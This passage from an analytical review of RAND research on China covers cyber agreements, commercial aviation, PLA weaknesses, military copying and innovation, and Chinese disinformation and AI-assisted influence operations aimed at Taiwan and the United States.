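Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, which had held its own informal cyber talks with Chinese officials since 2009, was more hopeful. In *U.S./China Cyber Detente*, Austin (2016) welcomed the RAND report's change of tone and its suggestion that the two countries had a stronger shared interest in restraint than most people thought. But Austin thought the two countries' dependence on each other in cyberspace had been studied far too little, and proposed that leading Chinese and American scholars research it together.

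The RAND report contains some evidence that China depends on American technology. Chinese participants in the unofficial talks complained that their credit-card and airline reservation systems were housed in the United States and that their offices relied on Microsoft. Austin thought that China increasingly felt obliged to cooperate rather than endanger its economic ties, which might explain why it gave way in 2015. But dependence also gives China a reason to replace American technology, and as it succeeded, it would have less reason to cooperate.

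Austin also observed that civilian networks and military assets are mixed in both countries. This is a problem for the proposed ban on attacking critical infrastructure, because a power grid that supplies homes may also supply a military base. Harold and colleagues thought an inexact definition of critical infrastructure would be enough, provided it was unambiguous. Even with such a definition, commanders might be reluctant to rule out attacking a grid that supplies an enemy base in wartime.

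### Where things stand

The skeptics now look closer to the truth. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 commitment. The hackers' campaign allegedly ran from 2006 to 2018, so some of the theft may never have stopped. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks to prepare for disruptive attacks in a crisis. China denied the accusation. The ban that Harold and colleagues proposed would have covered such intrusions, which the 2015 commitment did not.

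The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in its *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) that China "has escalated cyberattacks on the United States". This finding concerns cyberattacks in general, so it does not establish how much commercial theft continues.

Other RAND researchers returned to the idea of an agreement in October 2025, the month of Harold's AI papers. In *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) recommended a mix of public accords and private understandings to limit cyber competition, starting with the most dangerous acts, such as undermining critical infrastructure short of major war. They took the 2015 deal as proof that "limited, temporary changes in Chinese behavior" were possible, and thought Washington would again have to impose consequences on China to get them.

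RAND promoted *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) in its October 16 newsletter but later withdrew it. In July 2026, the report's page still read "withdrawn for further review" and gave no further reason. RAND's general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, allows for withdrawal over research standards or "other reasons". The cyber recommendation is therefore not a current RAND recommendation, though the withdrawal alone does not show that it was unsound.

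Mazarr and colleagues also suggested that the two countries promise to limit their use of AI-powered cyber capabilities in peacetime. This promise would be even harder to verify than the 2016 proposal. An electricity company that found hidden code in its network would need to establish both who put it there and whether they had used AI to do so.

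## What the co-authored reports say about China's industry, military and online influence

The value of keeping AI inputs from China depends partly on how well China can manage without them. Harold and other RAND researchers began studying that ability in aircraft manufacturing and the armed forces more than a decade before the AI papers. They later examined how China uses social media against its opponents. Most of these reports have several authors, but Harold wrote a 2018 report on military aerospace by himself.

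### Passenger aircraft

In *The Effectiveness of China's Industrial Policies in Commercial Aviation Manufacturing*, Crane, Luoto and colleagues asked whether the Chinese government could create a "national champion", a favored company strong enough to compete abroad. They also asked how well foreign manufacturers with factories in China had kept key technologies from future Chinese competitors.

The champion was COMAC, a state-owned company set up in 2008 to compete with Boeing and Airbus. China planned to assemble foreign designs first, then develop its own with foreign help, and finally build an airliner without foreign help. Crane and colleagues examined six policies besides the creation of COMAC. Three supplied money and customers: launch aid (government money for developing a new aircraft), pressure on state-owned airlines to buy Chinese planes, and loans and diplomacy to persuade other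 countries to buy them. The other three were ways to get foreign technology and work. China steered orders to foreign manufacturers that had assembly plants or suppliers in the country, made foreign suppliers form joint ventures with Chinese partners, and bought foreign companies and technologies.

RAND's *China Faces Several Obstacles to Building Successful Domestic Commercial Aircraft Industry* (2014), the press release for the report, says that billions of dollars had not produced a commercially viable aircraft and probably would not for the foreseeable future. COMAC had trouble with systems integration, or getting an aircraft's many parts to work together, and its regional jet, the ARJ21, still had no Chinese safety certificate. The industry more than doubled its output between 2005 and 2010 but still accounted for only 0.17 percent of China's industrial output. China's share of world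 exports of commercial aviation products was 1.3 percent in 2011. Harold predicted that even the finished planes were "not likely to be competitive with commercial aircraft now available". Beijing would then have to decide whether to spend billions more on another generation.

Foreign companies wanted competitive parts and sales to Chinese airlines, but feared that the Chinese government would take their technology. Crane and colleagues suggested that Washington and the European Union negotiate to get Boeing and Airbus to rely less on buying Chinese components to win orders.

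The judgment about competitiveness has held up well. The ARJ21 got its certificate later in 2014. Aboulafia (2025) testified that COMAC had delivered about 150 by February 2025, all but three to Chinese customers. The three exports went to an Indonesian airline that is effectively Chinese-owned. Such sales are weak evidence that an airline with a free choice would buy the plane. COMAC's larger jet, the C919, still relies on Western parts, and CSIS's *Industrial Policy Without Illusions* puts its production far behind Boeing's and Airbus's.

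Ezell (2026), in *COMAC*, calls the company a looming threat to the global aviation industry. This is compatible with the 2014 findings, because COMAC could take many sales from Boeing and Airbus inside China even if foreign airlines never want its planes. Crane and colleagues mainly studied the plane, but the lost sales matter more for Boeing's workers.

The aircraft result does not apply directly to AI. Crane and colleagues compared aviation with high-speed trains, wind power and cars to see whether policies that had worked in one industry would work in another. CSIS contrasts aviation with electric cars, which Chinese companies now export in growing numbers. AI models are more like the cars, since a foreign user can try a model cheaply and does not need decades of spare parts. Advanced memory chips are more like aircraft, since CXMT's low yields also reflect the difficulty of making a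 very complicated process work reliably, which money alone does not solve quickly.

### The PLA's weaknesses

*China's Incomplete Military Transformation* (Chase, Engstrom and colleagues, 2015) examined where the PLA still fell short after two decades of rapid modernization. Chase and colleagues wrote it for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which released it in February 2015. They define weakness by how well the PLA can perform a given mission. In the most serious cases, it cannot perform the mission at all. In less serious ones, it can try but runs a high risk of failure, or it succeeds inefficiently.

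Chase and colleagues relied mainly on the PLA's own writers. They reviewed more than 300 recent articles from Communist Party and military journals and newspapers, along with textbooks for mid-career officers, and compared them with assessments by the American, Taiwanese and Japanese governments and by research institutes.

Many of the PLA's problems were institutional, including an outdated command structure, corruption, and soldiers and officers without enough education or technical skill. Its training was often unrealistic. It lacked transport aircraft and specialized planes, such as those for surveillance, and was weak at hunting submarines and defending its fleet from air attack. Chinese strategists thought the central problem was that the army, navy and air force could not fight well together. The defense industry suffered from monopolies, cost overruns and poor quality control. Chase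 and colleagues concluded that these weaknesses raised the risk of failure in several missions, including some in a conflict over Taiwan, though the PLA had become much better at countering American intervention.

Chase and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this evidence. Censors had approved the articles, and the same criticisms recurred so often that they looked like official talking points, perhaps meant to help Xi Jinping consolidate control of the military. The most sensitive weaknesses presumably never appeared in print. Chase and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that the PLA had written so much mainly to deceive foreigners, since it would have misled its own officers as well. That is a good argument against wholesale deception, though particular articles could still be exaggerated. Some outside assessments relied on the same Chinese articles, so Chase and colleagues tried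 not to count agreement with them as confirmation.

Events soon supported the main finding and made part of it outdated. From late 2015, Xi reorganized the command structure that PLA writers had been criticizing, replacing the military regions with theater commands that direct forces from several services. The criticism was evidently more than propaganda. A list of the PLA's admitted weaknesses is therefore a better guide to what the PLA will try to fix than to how it would fight ten years later.

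### When China copies and when it innovates

In *Defeat, Not Merely Compete*, written for the U.S. Air Force, Harold (2018) asked how far competition with the United States shapes China's military aircraft, missiles and space systems, and how China decides whether to copy a foreign capability, develop its own or do without.

Chinese publications were useful on broad goals but rarely addressed these choices. Harold therefore relied heavily on more than a dozen anonymous interviews with American specialists, most of whom had studied the PLA for at least two decades. Harold also thanks Tai Ming Cheung, a co-author of the 2015 report, for sharing insights, so the two reports are not fully independent. The interviews are good evidence of what well-informed Americans believed, but Chinese officials might have explained their decisions differently.

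Harold defines copying as stealing or imitating foreign designs or ways of operating, even if China adapts them afterward. He defines innovation as developing something mainly through China's own efforts, or solving a military problem in a new way. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and a single aircraft can involve both.

Harold's findings suggest that China starts with the missions the Communist Party has given the PLA and largely ignores capabilities that do not help with them, however much the Americans value those capabilities. For example, the PLA put little effort into supporting ground troops from the air because it expected to fight mainly at sea and in the air. Until recently it also had little need for refueling aircraft, since it planned to fight close to home.

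If China does need the capability, it may try to buy it. The United States and its allies have refused to sell China arms since 1989, but Russia, Ukraine and Israel have all supplied military technology, which Chinese engineers often took apart and reproduced. If nobody will sell, China tries to steal the design or learn by watching. Harold writes that the PLA "has copied when it can and innovated where it must". China generally prefers copying because it is cheap and fast, and innovates when buying and copying are impossible or do not suit its needs.

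Missiles are the best example of Chinese military innovation. China's bombers and fighters would probably not have survived an attack on a well-defended enemy, so the PLA built long-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads to do the same job. It later adapted the idea to threaten aircraft carriers. Innovation was also easier in missiles because China's leaders had protected the missile and space programs from political interference, while the air force had developed around Soviet equipment and habits.

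Harold concluded that China wants to deter American intervention, above all over Taiwan, and to win if deterrence fails, rather than to match the United States for its own sake. The specialists largely agreed about this aim but disagreed about how much China copies the United States. One saw little copying, while another saw "a lot of imitation across the board". Harold acknowledged that the ratings of imitation are somewhat subjective, and that unclassified sources cannot prove that a particular aircraft is a copy. Some skills are also very hard to copy. One specialist pointed out that the PLA could not learn to supply a long campaign just by watching others.

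This work complicates Harold's later advice on AI. The 2018 account implies that China will respond to the loss of foreign memory chips by copying or innovating, as CXMT is doing, but that this can take a long time. Harold noted in 2018 that China still could not make military-grade fighter engines, decades after it first wanted them. It has since put Chinese engines in the J-20, its main stealth fighter.

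The military record is also much better than the commercial one. Harold recounts that RAND researchers in 1995 did not expect the Chinese air force to become much more formidable by 2005, though they thought it might by 2015. He thinks China's progress in military aerospace repeatedly met or exceeded the most optimistic forecasts. The gap between the military and commercial records is probably due to different customers. The PLA has to buy Chinese weapons when foreigners will not sell, and it will pay almost any price for weapons that work against a particular opponent near China's coast, whereas an airline has to make money. AI has both military and commercial customers, so China could fail to win many foreign buyers and still build the military systems that worry Washington most.

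### Disinformation and the case of Taiwan

In *Chinese Disinformation Efforts on Social Media*, Harold, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Hornung (2021) asked how China might use false information online against the United States and its armed forces in a crisis. Air Force Special Operations Command commissioned the research. RAND published the report in July 2021 (Overt Defense, *New RAND Studies Tackle Foreign Disinformation in the United States*, 2021), but the three researchers had finished their draft in August 2019 and changed little afterward, so the evidence was already old. They did not analyze China's false claims about COVID-19 in depth and left out TikTok.

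They defined disinformation as false, distorted or misleadingly presented information, almost always about a specific event, that is meant to change opinion or behavior abroad fairly quickly. They did not count ordinary propaganda about China's virtues or its territorial claims.

Harold and colleagues began with PLA writings and found no official doctrine for social media. Of the PLA's core texts on strategy, only a 2015 textbook mentioned social media. The number of journal articles by military authors that referred to it rose sharply from 2010 to 2017 and then leveled off. Harold and colleagues thought the PLA might have learned what it needed and moved on to applying it, but they acknowledged that their search could have missed articles.

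Most of the authors were propaganda specialists writing about open messaging. They wanted the PLA to respond before opinion hardened, keep attention on favorable subjects, and revise messages that failed. A smaller group of articles covered deception. One tactic, "public opinion decapitation", is to ruin an enemy leader's reputation to weaken the leader's authority over the armed forces. Another is to make a government message look as if ordinary citizens wrote it. A student at a PLA institute published a study of the vocabulary and sentence patterns that Taiwanese people use online, which could help a mainland writer pass as a local. These articles show what interested their authors, and Harold and colleagues had to infer from them and from interviews what the PLA would actually do.

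Most of the evidence about practice comes from Taiwan, where the researchers spent a week in early 2019 and met more than 75 officials, academics, civil-society workers and other experts. They describe a dozen suspected cases. In 2017 a rumor spread that President Tsai Ing-wen's government planned to ban incense, firecrackers and the burning of "ghost money", a traditional offering, and an estimated 10,000 people marched in protest. Investigators eventually traced the rumor to a Chinese content farm, a business that mass-produces cheap online articles. In May 2018 another rumor claimed that the foreign minister of Honduras was in Beijing to break ties with Taiwan. To disprove it, Taiwan's foreign ministry asked for a photograph of the minister with Taiwan's ambassador.

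A third case shows how easily attribution can go wrong. After a typhoon stranded travelers at an airport in Osaka in 2018, a story spread that China's consulate had sent buses to rescue Taiwanese tourists while Taiwan's office did nothing. The office's director, Su Chii-cherng, later died by suicide. Researchers in Taiwan told Harold and his colleagues in January 2019 that the story had come from China. That December, Taiwanese authorities charged two Taiwanese citizens with creating and spreading it. China may have helped it spread, but nobody had established that when the report came out.

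Harold and colleagues admitted that much of what they learned was "impressionistic" and rested on plausible local interpretations. The same caution should apply to their numbers. One interviewee said China aimed 2,400 pieces of disinformation at Taiwan every day, but they could not confirm this. Twitter and Facebook had firmer figures on a different campaign, against the Hong Kong protests of 2019. Twitter identified 936 active accounts and another 200,000 it had already suspended. Facebook found only five accounts, three pages and seven groups, which had reached about 18,000 users.

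They concluded that China was using Taiwan as a "test bed" and that the results were mixed, limited and mostly political. Tsai's reelection in January 2020, against a candidate whom Chinese accounts had apparently promoted, is consistent with limited results. They found little evidence of similar campaigns in Singapore, the Philippines or Japan, where China seemed to prefer other kinds of influence.

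Harold and colleagues predicted that ethnic Chinese members of the US armed forces would be among the first American targets of Chinese disinformation, because China could reach them through Chinese-language platforms and believed they would be receptive. They based this reasonable prediction on Chinese writings and on China's treatment of Chinese communities abroad. They recommended giving these service members resources to recognize disinformation, but if commanders did this badly, it could easily make their peers suspect them. Harold and colleagues also recommended training everyone, which avoids most of that risk.

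Many of the Taiwanese experts blamed the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which China created in its 2015 reforms to handle space, cyber and information warfare. In 2018 Harold called this arrangement innovative but untested. China dissolved the force in April 2024 and split its work among separate aerospace, cyberspace and information support forces. The report's account of who runs these campaigns is now out of date, although the people and units probably continued their work under new commands.

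Harold also contributed to two broader RAND studies. *Hostile Social Manipulation* (2019) compares Russia and China and covers forgeries, harassment and conspiracy theories as well as social media campaigns. *Combating Foreign Disinformation on Social Media* (2021) is the overview volume for the series that includes the China report. It also covers North Korea and draws on more than 150 interviews. It finds that such campaigns may be more nuanced than people commonly suppose.

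### AI in Chinese influence operations

In the China report, Harold and colleagues discussed AI mostly as a future development. They noted that the PLA was moving toward what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, or warfare that relies on AI, and suggested that the United States consider AI tools for flagging disinformation quickly. Their most specific evidence was a June 2019 article on using AI to run networks of automated accounts, written by researchers connected with Base 311, the PLA's main psychological warfare unit. China had not regularly relied on such accounts before COVID-19, but Harold and colleagues thought the article pointed to greater future use.

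They also wondered whether the PLA could produce convincing material in foreign languages. Generative AI, which writes fluent text, has since removed much of that difficulty. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, one of Harold's two co-authors, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2024 about how the technology could affect the PLA's influence operations.

Later that year Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Smith and three other researchers, not including Harold, published a longer RAND study. They used Chinese-language sources to examine how the Chinese military (PLA) thinks about online influence and has put those ideas into practice. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they concluded AI tools had "greatly increased the impact" of three types of operation against the United States. Military writings are good evidence of what the PLA hopes AI will do, but measuring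 AI's impact on Americans would require evidence about the audience.

Companies that make AI models have some direct evidence of how people use them. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten recent cases of misuse of its models and judged that four, including influence campaigns and hacking, probably originated in China. In one, the operators generated comments attacking a Taiwanese video game about resisting the Communist Party. OpenAI's investigators said that AI had not generally helped these operations reach a larger audience. OpenAI can observe only the use of its own models, so its count excludes campaigns that used Chinese open-weight models instead.
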